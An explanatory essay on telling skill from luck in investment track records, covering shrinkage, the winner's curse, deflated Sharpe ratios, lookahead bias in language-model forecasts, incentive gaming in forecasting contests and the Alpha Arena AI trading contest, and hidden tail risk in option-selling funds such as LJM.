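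Outside games, people usually have to estimate the probabilities. The free-throw calculation for the Pistons and Clippers used the usual success rate of 75% as the average of its control variate. If the Clippers were better shooters than most, that calculation counted some of their skill as luck. A hospital could compare the number of a surgeon's patients who died with the number expected at a death rate of 8% per operation, but a surgeon who took on frailer patients would look worse than she was.

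For many decisions, nobody can list everything that might have happened. A company that launches a product can't work out every way its competitors and customers might have responded, or how likely each response was. It is also hard to build a value function without many similar cases to learn from. Poker programs get theirs by playing against themselves millions of times, while a company may launch only a few products in a decade.

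## Investment funds and backtests: separating skill from luck in a track record

Investors can't calculate the odds that share prices will rise the way poker analysts can calculate the odds of winning a hand, so they have to estimate from a fund's past returns how much of its success was luck. They also tend to notice a fund only after it has done well, which makes luck a more likely explanation.

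### Dividing a return into skill and luck

A fund's excess return is the amount by which it beats a comparable portfolio that needs no stock-picking. The fund's average excess return over T years, x, is the manager's skill, s, plus luck, e. If luck in one year has a standard deviation of σ and does not carry over into the next, e has a standard deviation of σ/√T. The economist John Cochrane uses this formula in his notes on fund returns.

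Suppose that skill averages zero across managers, with a standard deviation of τ, and that an investor estimates a manager's skill as some fraction b of x. The estimate misses by (1 − b)s − be, so the average squared miss is (1 − b)²τ² + b²σ²/T. This is smallest when

b = τ² / (τ² + σ²/T)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each result towards the average. For τ, a reasonable figure is 1.25% a year before fees, an estimate by Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*. If σ is 5%, a fund that has beaten its benchmark by 4% a year deserves the following credit:

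| Length of record | Fraction credited to skill (b) | Estimated skill per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6% | 0.2% |
| 5 years | 24% | 1.0% |
| 16 years | 50% | 2.0% |
| 50 years | 76% | 3.0% |

The last column is also the best forecast of the fund's excess return next year, since future luck averages zero. Funds with the best records will therefore tend to do worse afterwards, and those with the worst records better, even if every manager's skill stays the same. This is regression to the mean. An investor who fires last year's top manager because her skill seems to have declined may be reacting only to the end of her good luck.

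### How long a record has to be

A common standard for evidence of skill is an average yearly excess return at least two standard errors above zero. If a manager's true yearly excess return is μ, and luck makes her yearly results vary around it with standard deviation σ, her average over T years is expected to lie μ√T/σ standard errors above zero. This equals 2 when T = (2σ/μ)². If μ is half of σ, she needs 16 years. If μ is a quarter of σ, for example 1.25% and 5%, she needs 64.

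Even these figures understate the time needed. After 16 years, the first manager has only a 50% chance of passing the test, because her luck is as likely to be bad as good. She needs about 32 years for an 80% chance. Few managers run the same fund for that long, and their skill may change in the meantime.

### Fund returns in a world without skill

One fund's record is usually too short to judge, but thousands of records together can show whether luck alone explains the spread of results. Fama and French studied 3,156 American share funds from January 1984 to September 2006. They estimated each fund's alpha, its average return beyond that of a passive portfolio with similar exposure to the market, small companies and cheap shares. They then subtracted this alpha from the fund's monthly returns, which removed any sign of skill but kept the variation from month to month.

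Next they drew 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and estimated every fund's alpha again from those months. They did this 10,000 times. Using the same months for all the funds preserved the luck that funds share, such as a good month for small companies. The table compares the average simulation with the actual results. Each figure is an alpha divided by its standard error:

| Position among the funds | Simulated, no skill | Actual, after fees | Actual, before fees |
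|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, even most top funds did no better than they would have if every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. Before fees, the actual results are more spread out in both directions than luck alone would produce, which suggests that some managers add value and others destroy it. The evidence that some add value is moderate, since about 8% of the simulations produced a 95th percentile higher than the actual one.

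Fama and French estimated τ by finding how much real skill would reproduce this extra spread. Their estimate implies that fewer than 16% of managers add more than 1.25% a year before fees. The average fund's fees were about 1.3% a year, so few managers could cover them.

### The dispute over how many managers are skilled

Other researchers using similar data reached a different answer. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) describe a 2006 study by Kosowski et al. of 1,788 American funds. Nine of the funds would be expected to achieve an alpha of 10% a year over five years by luck alone, but 29 did.

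Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on simulated funds whose skill they had set. When no fund had skill, Kosowski's method, set to give false alarms 10% of the time, gave them 20% to 29% of the time in a sample based on 1984 to 1988. The method simulates each fund separately and so misses the luck that funds share. Fama and French's method gave false alarms only 3% to 8% of the time but often missed funds that were skilled. Its simulations sometimes gave a short-lived fund very few months of data, which produced extremely good results by chance and set the threshold for real funds too high. After correcting this, Harvey and Liu found evidence of skill that fell between the findings of the two earlier studies.

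A third method estimates how many funds have zero alpha. Each fund gets a p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least as far from zero as the fund's own. The p-values of zero-alpha funds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 40% of them should exceed 0.6. If 300 of 1,000 funds have p-values above 0.6, and nearly all of those are zero-alpha funds, there must be about 750 zero-alpha funds. About 19 of these would land in the top 2.5% of what luck can produce. If 25 funds appear there, the false discovery rate, which is the share of them that are merely lucky, is about three quarters.

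Using this approach, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) found that 75% of funds had zero alpha after expenses. They also found that a significant proportion of managers were skilled before 1996, but almost none were by 2006. *The fair reward problem* (2019) gives their other estimates as 24% unskilled and 0.6% skilled.

The method's weak point is its assumption about high p-values, since a fund with modest skill can easily have one too. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou calculated in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* that the method misclassifies 65% of funds with a true alpha of plus or minus 2% as having zero alpha. In their reply, Scaillet, Barras and Wermers (2019) showed that the bias shrinks considerably under other reasonable assumptions and with data up to 2018. Researchers are still refining such methods, as in *Optimal Radial Weighting for Robust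 Mutual Fund Selection* (2026).

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as skill. In a model by the economists Berk and Green, investors add money to a good manager's fund until it is too large for her to invest as profitably. Her investors then earn no extra return after costs, although she is still skilled. Fama and French object that the model predicts an extra return of exactly zero after costs for funds as a group, while the actual figure is below zero. The model could still explain why a particular skilled manager earns no extra return after fees. Researchers agree more closely that few funds reliably beat their costs and that it is very hard to tell which ones do.

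### Why the best record may not belong to the best manager

Shrinkage with a single value of b never changes the order of the funds, so the fund with the best record still has the highest estimated skill. This ranking can be wrong when some records depend on luck more than others.

Suppose half of all funds hold broad portfolios, where luck has a standard deviation of 1% a year over a five-year record. The other half make a few concentrated bets, where it is 5%. Skill has the same average of zero and standard deviation of 1.25% in both groups, and an investor sees only the return:

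| Average yearly excess return | Chance that the fund makes concentrated bets | Expected skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 0.46% |
| 3% | 60% | 0.83% |
| 6% | 99% | 0.37% |

A fund that beats the market by 6% is probably less skilled than one that beats it by 3%, because only concentrated funds are likely to beat it by 6%, and their returns are weak evidence of skill. A fund would need to beat the market by about 14% for its expected skill to match that of the fund that beats it by 3%.

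The very top performers can be less skilled on average than those just below them, as Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu described in 2012. In their model, success makes further success more likely, and this feedback is stronger in some settings than in others. *A normative theory of luck* explains that exceptional success tends to come from settings with strong feedback, where early luck can outweigh merit. A fund might be in such a setting if early gains attracted new money, which it then used to push up the prices of the shares it already held.

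This also affects how employers should select people. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, shows that the average skill of the survivors of selection can rise at first and then fall, even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking. An investor can avoid the problem in the table by checking how concentrated each fund is, although some funds hide the risk of rare large losses.

### The winner's curse

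Choosing the best result from many creates a bias even if each result is an unbiased estimate. Suppose an investor estimates the value of several strategies and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Each strategy's estimate equals its true value on average. The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best strategy, so on average it is at least as high as the best strategy's true value. The chosen strategy can't be worth more than that, so the winning estimate is on average at least as high as the chosen strategy's true value, and it is higher whenever errors can affect which strategy wins.

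According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the term "optimizer's curse" seems to come from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. It repeats their example of three options that are all worth zero, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. With 30 such options, the expected disappointment is about 2.04.

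The optimizer's curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the others, because estimation errors are then less likely to determine which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the disappointment figures in their original paper, but this pattern remained.

Fund companies can exploit the effect. Fama and French note that companies commonly give new funds some starting money and typically open them to the public only if the early returns are attractive. A company that starts ten funds and opens the best one can advertise an excellent record that would be unsurprising even if none of its managers had any skill. To limit this problem, Fama and French counted a fund only once it had $5 million in assets.

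Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate before choosing. Suppose true excess returns vary around zero with a standard deviation of 3%. Strategy A has an estimated return of 10% with a standard error of 8%, and strategy B has 6% with a standard error of 2%. Shrinkage lowers A to 1.2% and B to 4.2%, so the investor should choose B. If the assumed spread of true returns is right, the shrunken estimates will be neither too high nor too low on average, even for the chosen strategy. Thousands of past fund records provide an estimate of that spread for funds, but it is hard to estimate for a new type of strategy, which has no such history.

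### A thousand worthless strategies

The winner's curse is especially strong in backtests, which calculate what a trading strategy would have earned on past data, because a computer can test thousands of strategies in an afternoon. *The fair reward problem* recounts how David Leinweber, a portfolio manager, searched a United Nations data disc and found that the best historical predictor of American share prices was butter production in Bangladesh. He published the result as a joke, and says people still contact him hoping to use it.

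Traders usually compare strategies by their Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that earns 5% a year more than government bills, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5. By the earlier formula, it would take 16 years of returns for that 5% average to be two standard errors above zero.

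For a worthless strategy, the true Sharpe ratio is zero and the measured one has a standard error of about 1/√T. Over five years, this is 0.447. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 1,000 worthless strategies should show a Sharpe ratio of about 3.24 × 0.447 = 1.45. The expected best result grows with the number of strategies:

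| Worthless strategies tested on five years of data | Expected best yearly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.18 |

About 13 of the 1,000 strategies would have a ratio above 1 by luck, and each would still have an expected future ratio of zero. Someone who saw only the winner, at 1.45, would calculate that luck had less than a one in 1,000 chance of producing it, which would be correct if the trader had tested only one strategy. Using 20 years of data would halve the expected best ratio to about 0.72.

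### The deflated Sharpe ratio

In 2014, David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction to test whether the best of many strategies did better than luck would produce after that many attempts. For example, it can be applied when the best of 1,000 strategies has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.8 over 60 months.

1. **Count the attempts.** Include every strategy the trader tried, and measure how widely their Sharpe ratios vary. Here there are 1,000, with a standard deviation of 0.447.
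2. **Find the luck benchmark.** This is the expected best ratio if all of the strategies are worthless, which is 1.45.
3. **Calculate the winner's standard error.** With n months of returns and a monthly Sharpe ratio of S, it is √[(1 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × S²) / (n − 1)]. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis is higher when extreme months are more common. For returns that follow a bell curve, they are 0 and 3. The monthly ratio is 1.8/√12 = 0.52, and the standard error is 0.139, or 0.48 in yearly terms.
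4. **Compare the two.** The winner is (1.8 − 1.45)/0.48 = 0.73 standard errors above the benchmark. The deflated Sharpe ratio converts this into a probability using the bell curve, which gives 77%.

A common standard is 95%, so the strategy fails. Without correcting for the 1,000 attempts, the same calculation would give 99.99%. If the returns had a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 6, the deflated figure would fall further, to about 72%.

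The first step is the weak point. Many of the 1,000 strategies may be near copies of each other. If they amounted to only 50 independent attempts with the same spread, the benchmark would be 1.01 and the strategy would just pass. A trader can also forget or fail to mention the attempts that didn't work.

A strict test also rejects good strategies. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would have less than a 1% chance of passing the 1,000-attempt test after five years. *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (Harvey and Liu, 2020) therefore proposes setting the threshold by weighing the cost of missing a good manager against the cost of choosing a lucky one. The paper found that existing methods have little power to detect managers who outperform.

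### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, López de Prado and two colleagues proposed another test, which checks whether a trader's method for choosing the best strategy would have worked on data she had not used.

1. Make a table with one row for each month and one column for each strategy.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of blocks, such as ten half-year blocks for five years of data.
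3. Use five blocks to choose the best strategy, then rank it against the others on the remaining five.
4. Repeat this for all 252 ways of dividing ten blocks into two sets of five.
5. Calculate how often the chosen strategy ranks in the bottom half on the remaining blocks. This is the probability of backtest overfitting.

If the strategies are worthless, the past winner should have about a 50% probability of ending up in the bottom half. If that probability is close to zero, the trader is picking up a lasting difference between the strategies, but the winner may still be unprofitable. For example, if all the strategies lose money and differ mainly in their trading costs, the one with the lowest costs will keep ranking first while losing money.

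Because the test uses only five years of data, it also can't show how a strategy would perform in conditions that did not occur in those years. The test assumes, too, that the strategy was developed without the blocks of data used to check it, which is often false with a language model.

### Models that remember what happened

A language model learns from text up to a certain date, its training cutoff. If a tester gives it a headline from 2020 and asks whether a share will rise, its training text may already include the result. Splitting the past into blocks does not help if that text covers all of them.

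In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name and a date, and asked whether the company's shares went up or down that day. The model, made by Meta, has a cutoff of December 2023. It could also answer "unknown". The sum of the probabilities it assigned to "up" and "down" measures how strongly it seems to recall the day.

For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares rose about 318% after news of a government loan to make drug ingredients, the model put the probability of "up" at about 99.99%. Across the test period up to 2023, recall was almost complete on about 23% of company days. In 2024, after the cutoff, recall was close to zero on all 7,806 company days.

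Gao and colleagues then tested whether recall improved the model's forecasts. The model rated 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for the share price. On average, each step up this scale predicted a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. The estimated effect was 0.14 points on days with no recall and 0.30 points on days with full recall. By this estimate, recall accounts for about a third of the average effect. An increase of one standard deviation in recall strengthened the share-price forecasts by 32%. In a second test, on companies' future investment spending, the same increase strengthened the forecasts by 12%.

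Recall could also be strongest on days with dramatic news, when a headline would tell even someone with no memory of the result more. But the model's answers also predicted returns when the question included no headline, and only on days when its recall was high. This is hard to explain without memory. The model also had some real ability, since its ratings of headlines still predicted returns in 2024, when it could not have known the results.

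*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested 15 models on monthly economic data shown with the true date, no date, or a date five and a half years off. Each model predicted the market's direction, and Jia measured how much more often it predicted a fall in crisis months than in calm ones. Showing the date widened this gap significantly in all six of the 2026 models, four of the five from 2025, and none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. Many models also followed the false dates. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, tended to predict a fall when data from another period was labelled with a date in the 2008 financial crisis.

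Hiding the date may not be enough, because other clues to the period accounted for 57% of the total effect in GPT-5.4-mini. Testers also can't use one cutoff date for every model. The cutoffs Jia measured ranged over 22 months, and most were earlier than the developers' stated dates, by up to eight months. For five models, the measured cutoff fell within the period a tester would have assumed was safe.

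### Longer and wider retests

The simplest check on a trading system is to run it on data from after the cutoff. Jia reports that *Profit Mirage* (Li et al., 2025) did this with five trading systems, and their Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62%. A system with a ratio of 2 would drop to between about 0.8 and 1. Memory may not explain the whole fall. The designers probably chose settings that worked well on the earlier data, so the winner's curse would have lowered the later results too, and the market may also have become harder to predict.

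Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested language-model investing strategies over two decades and more than 100 shares in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* Earlier studies often used a few well-known shares over short periods. In the broader test, most of the reported advantage disappeared. The strategies were too cautious when the market rose and took too much risk when it fell. Most of the test period came before the models' training cutoffs, so remembering those years should have improved the results. The poor results suggest that the choice of shares and dates had made the strategies in earlier studies look better than they were.

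Developers can also try to remove what a model has memorised. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) describes a method that trains one small model on the information to be forgotten and another on the information to be kept. As the large model generates text, the method lowers the scores of words that the first small model rates as more likely than the second does. This made Google's Gemma 3 much less likely to name company takeovers it had memorised, with almost no loss of general ability. But the method can become unreliable when the small models are suited to a different answer format, and forgetting selected takeovers is easier than forgetting everything that happened after a certain date. Training a model only on text from before that date is cleaner, but expensive.

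Testing after the cutoff avoids the memory problem but leaves little data. After one year, the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is about 1, so a strategy with a true ratio of 1 needs four years to be two standard errors above zero. By then, the model's developers will probably have replaced it. The live cryptocurrency trial mentioned earlier lasted 21 days, so the standard error for a single account is about 4.2.

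A tester can learn faster by scoring many separate forecasts instead of one portfolio's returns. Gao and colleagues' 2024 sample had 7,568 headlines, and with just that one year of data, the estimated effect of the model's ratings on the next day's returns was more than six standard errors above zero. This shows that the ratings contained information about those returns, but a trader would profit only if the gains from using them exceeded trading costs.

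## Forecasting contests and option-selling funds: how rewards for outcomes change risk-taking

The methods for separating skill from luck in a fund's record assume that managers would invest the same way however they were judged. But managers who know how they will be judged can adapt. A prize for the best result encourages risks that make extreme results more likely, and pay for steady gains encourages risks that rarely show up in the record.

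### A forecaster who reports 0.7 instead of 0.6

Suppose two forecasters both know that an event has a 60% chance of happening, and a prize goes to whoever has the smaller squared error. If both report 0.6, they tie and a coin toss decides. If one of them reports 0.7 instead, she is closer whenever the event happens, so she wins 60% of the time. Yet her forecast has become worse on average:

- Reporting 0.6 gives an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.
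- Reporting 0.7 gives 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.7² = 0.25.

If the organiser paid each forecaster according to her own squared error, she would do best to report 0.6. The prize removes that incentive because a narrow win is worth as much as a wide one. Her rival can then report 0.71, and the two keep raising their reports until both reach 1. Neither then gains by lowering her report, since a lower report would win only 40% of the time. The organiser learns that both think the event is more likely than not, but not how likely they think it is.

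Most forecasters care about accuracy as well as winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled people who want both a good score and a better score than their rival. They found that such forecasters still typically do best by reporting probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. The paper also shows how a decision-maker can revise her own probability after hearing from competitive forecasters.

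With more rivals, an honest forecaster may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice, the best forecaster, can win only by reporting 0 or 1.

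This kind of gaming happens in real contests. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, run by the data-science company Kaggle. He had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Adding more events does not always restore honesty. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that however many events there are, the best forecaster can have a reason to report more moderate probabilities than she believes. As the favourite, she wants fewer of the surprises that an outsider needs to win. They also found that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are uncertain enough about the outcomes and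 about which of them is better.

Exaggeration can even help an organiser who averages the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model in which the average of exaggerated forecasts was more accurate than the average of honest ones. One reason is that each forecaster has only part of the available information, so the average of honest forecasts tends to be too cautious. But some other ways of combining forecasts consistently outperform simple averaging, and they can use honest forecasts.

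### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that a forecasting contest must choose its winner partly at random for honesty to always be strictly the best policy. Their solution is a weighted lottery in which all forecasters start with an equal chance of winning. Each forecaster's chance then rises or falls according to how their score compares with the average score of the others.

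With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning is 50% plus half of her score minus her rival's. A score is 1 minus the squared error. In the example above, the forecaster who reports 0.7 has an expected score of 0.75 against her rival's 0.76. Exaggerating therefore lowers her chance of winning from 50% to 49.5%, so she should report 0.6.

But luck then plays a much larger part in choosing the winner. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, forecasters still do best by being honest, and the most accurate one becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows.

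That number can be very large. Suppose one perfect forecaster competes with 99 terrible ones over 100 events. The perfect forecaster expects to win two lotteries and each of the others expects to win about one, but the luckiest of the 99 will usually win four or more.

Frongillo and colleagues calculated how many events a contest needs to reliably pick a winner close to the best forecaster. For a 95% chance that the winner's average squared error is within 0.1 of the best among 100 forecasters, their formula gives about 444,000 events if the lotteries choose the winner. If all forecasters reported honestly regardless, choosing the top scorer would need only about 1,500. These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer events may be enough in practice, but the Kaggle contest had only the equivalent of 2,278 events for 442 forecasters.

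Their own method also picks the winner at random, but favours high total scores more strongly. Each forecaster's chance of winning changes gradually with her reports, so a slight exaggeration can't turn a certain loss into a certain win. Forecasters therefore have good reason to report something close to their true beliefs, though not exactly those beliefs. In return, the number of events needed grows about as slowly as it would if everyone were honest.

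### Funds that are behind in June

Investors put much more money into funds near the top of the yearly rankings, which makes the rankings a kind of contest. Suppose a fund is five percentage points behind the leader at mid-year, and the leader's second-half return will match the market's. If the trailing fund's return varies around the market's with a standard deviation of 3%, it has about a 5% chance of catching up. Raising the standard deviation to 10% increases that chance to 31%. Even if the extra trading costs the fund's investors one percentage point on average, the chance is 27%.

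Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, looked for this behaviour in 334 American growth funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year raised their volatility (how much their returns varied) more than funds that were winning. The difference grew as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to performance.

Later studies gave mixed results, partly because of how researchers sorted the funds, as Schwarz (2012) showed in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*. Ranking funds by their first-half returns also partly sorts them by how much risk they took. Unusual risk levels tend to return to normal, which can look like a reaction to the rankings. After correcting for this, Schwarz still found that trailing managers increased their risk.

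Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, reached a different conclusion using daily data from 1999 to 2022. Leading funds lowered their yearly volatility by 0.42 percentage points relative to funds in the middle, and trailing funds lowered theirs by 0.34. Funds with the largest leads lowered it most, as managers protecting first place would. Trailing managers may have reduced risk because they feared losing their jobs. On this evidence, trailing funds took more risk than leading funds only because the leading funds cut back further.

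Hedge funds, which face fewer restrictions, follow another pattern. *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (Gadgil and Andrews, 2024) used confidential regulatory filings covering 10,274 yearly fund records from 2013 to 2022. Both the best and the worst performers at mid-year raised their volatility compared with other funds. The effect was small. Funds at the bottom of the ranking had volatility about 0.2 percentage points higher than those at the top, while the average standard deviation of monthly returns was 4%.

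Together, these studies suggest that managers respond modestly to their position in the rankings, and that the direction of the response depends on what else they stand to lose.

### Alpha Arena

Public contests between AI models reward the top result in a similar way. In Alpha Arena, the research firm Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrencies. According to techntrek (2025), the models chose their trades without human oversight, using perpetuals on six coins. Perpetuals are contracts on a coin's price that have no expiry date and let traders bet more than they deposit. Nof1 gave every model the same instructions and market data, and told them to maximise profits.

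The first season ran for 17 days and ended on 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances:

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

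Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports a slightly higher loss for GPT-5, at more than 62%. Its headline, like much of the coverage, presents the ranking as a victory for Chinese models over American ones.

The ranking could easily have been different on another day. ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* reported that DeepSeek had $22,031 after nine days, ahead of Qwen's $18,014. DeepSeek then lost more than half its money in the remaining eight days.

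A rough calculation suggests that luck alone could produce gaps this large. If each account's value varied by about 10% a day, which is probably too low for accounts that could double in nine days, the standard deviation of the return over 17 days would be about 41%. Two equally good models trading independently would then finish at least as far apart as Qwen and DeepSeek 76% of the time. Among six such models, the average gap between first and last would be about 104 percentage points, while the actual gap was 81. If the models often made the same bets, luck would separate them less, but the results would still be weak evidence about which model trades best.

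A cautious entrant also had little chance of winning the contest. Suppose five accounts each have an independent, even chance of making money, and a sixth stays in cash. The sixth finishes first only if all the others lose money, which happens about 3% of the time. In the first season, an account that never traded would have come third.

Nof1 asked these models to make profits rather than to finish first, so the ranking may not have changed how they traded. The ranking would matter more if developers started adjusting models or their instructions to win. The model most likely to come first might then be the one that makes the largest bets.

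Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* examines whether a language model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. The trades may be better evidence on this question than the final balances. An evaluator can check how much a model borrowed, how often it traded and whether it followed its own plan, without knowing which way prices went next.

*Alibaba's Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain* reports that the researchers warned that short-term returns may reflect randomness. For the second season, they planned longer tests, other types of investment and several prompts for each model. Running several copies of each model would also help, because the differences between copies would give a direct estimate of how much luck affects returns. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that Alpha Arena had completed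 two seasons by November 2026.

A Qwen model also made the largest profit in a test on live currency markets, described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*. This is weak further evidence in its favour, because if six equally good models entered two contests, the same model would win both about one time in six.

### A fund that almost always makes money

A short contest can also favour an investor with steady gains and a small chance of ruin. Suppose a fund makes $1 a month on every $100 invested and pays it out, but each month has a 1 in 80 chance of losing the whole $100. The average month loses money:

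79/80 × $1 − 1/80 × $100 = −$0.26

Yet most of these funds look excellent for years. A fund has a (79/80)³⁶, or 64%, chance of getting through 36 months without a loss. After five years, 47% of the funds still have a perfect record, and after ten years 22% do.

The danger doesn't show up in the usual measures of risk. A surviving fund has earned exactly $1 every month, so its returns have a standard deviation of zero and its Sharpe ratio is infinite. Shrinkage doesn't help either, because an investor who estimates the role of luck from the variation in those returns will estimate it as zero.

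If the manager of such a fund takes 20% of each month's gain, he can expect to earn about $5.80 over three years for every $100 invested, while his investors can expect to lose about $13.40.

### Lo's option-selling fund

In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) used actual market prices to build a more realistic version, an imaginary fund called Capital Decimation Partners. The fund sells put options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A put option pays its buyer if the index falls below a set level, so selling one is like selling insurance against a crash. The fund's options pay out only if the index falls by more than about 7% within three months.

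| January 1992 to December 1999 | Option-selling fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Yearly Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

The strategy requires no skill at choosing shares. The fund's worst months, August and September 1998, gave some warning of the danger, but it made 27% in October and finished the year up 87%. An investor might have taken the recovery as proof of good management.

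Selling insurance against a crash can be a sound decision. Lo notes that insurers who cover catastrophes do it openly, estimate the possible losses, and keep enough money in reserve to pay them. It becomes a problem when investors mistake the premiums for returns earned through skill.

Investors may not recognize the risk even if they can see the fund's investments. Lo describes a second fund that sells no options but reproduces the gains and losses of someone who has sold put options. It does this by buying more of a share as the price falls and selling as the price rises, which looks like ordinary bargain hunting. An investor looking at weekly holdings of 500 different shares could easily miss the pattern.

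### Why pay schemes struggle to screen out imitators

Foster and Young showed in *The Hedge Fund Game* (2008) that unskilled managers can exploit any fee scheme that has no penalty for poor performance, because they can copy a skilled manager's record with a bet that usually pays off.

Suppose a skilled manager reliably turns $100 into $110 each year, after subtracting what a safe investment would earn. Each year, an imitator makes a fair bet that turns $100 into $110 with probability 100/110, about 91%, and otherwise loses everything. The bet adds nothing on average. But after five years, 62% of imitators have the same record as the skilled manager and can collect the same fees.

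*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) proved that no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. It also found that two often-proposed reforms, paying bonuses later if the results hold up and taking back bonuses already paid (clawbacks), do not stop the gaming unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies.

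The fund with the 1 in 80 monthly risk shows why. The table gives the manager's expected bonus for the first three years, per $100 invested:

| Rule for the 20% bonus | Expected bonus |
|---|---|
| Paid every month | $5.80 |
| Paid after three years, if the fund has survived | $4.60 |
| Paid after five years, if the fund has survived | $3.40 |

Delaying a manager's reward reduces his expected gain but never makes it negative, so an unskilled manager with no better option still has reason to run the fund. A clawback has the same weakness, and the manager may already have spent the money. To remove all the expected gain under the three-year rule, investors would need to fine him about $12.60 per $100 invested if the fund collapsed, or $12.6 million on a $100 million fund. Few managers could pay that, and a skilled one might refuse the job because even a good strategy can occasionally fail.

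Hedge funds often use a high-water mark: after a loss, the manager earns no performance fee until the fund regains its previous peak. This stops the manager from charging twice for the same gains, but he can close the fund and start another. Gadgil and Andrews found that funds below their high-water marks increased their volatility more than other funds did, so the rule can also encourage managers to gamble on a recovery.

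### The collapse of LJM

LJM, a Chicago investment firm, sold options on S&P 500 futures, which are contracts tied to the future level of the index. In February 2018, its funds lost more than $1 billion, about 80% of their value, over two trading days. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later sued the firm and its two portfolio managers for misleading investors about the risk.

According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2021), LJM told investors that the worst daily loss they should expect in its most cautious fund was about 20%, and said this figure came from testing how the fund would have done in past crises. The SEC alleged that the firm had instead doubled the fund's worst daily loss so far, about 9%, and rounded up. That method assumes the fund had already had a day close to the worst possible, but no one can tell from an option seller's record whether it did.

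LJM ran stress tests, which estimate what a portfolio would lose if a particular crisis happened now. The SEC alleged that on nearly every trading day from late 2016 to early 2018, these tests showed possible losses larger than the firm had disclosed, sometimes close to or above 100%. Meanwhile, the money LJM managed grew from about $450 million to $1.3 billion in two years. The firm cited its strong results in the 2008 crash in its marketing.

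The case ended in June 2025, when the defendants accepted final judgments without admitting or denying the allegations. The amounts listed by the SEC (2025) total about $6 million in repaid gains, interest and penalties, or roughly 0.6% of the losses. The court also barred the two managers from most investment work, one for three years and the other for one year.

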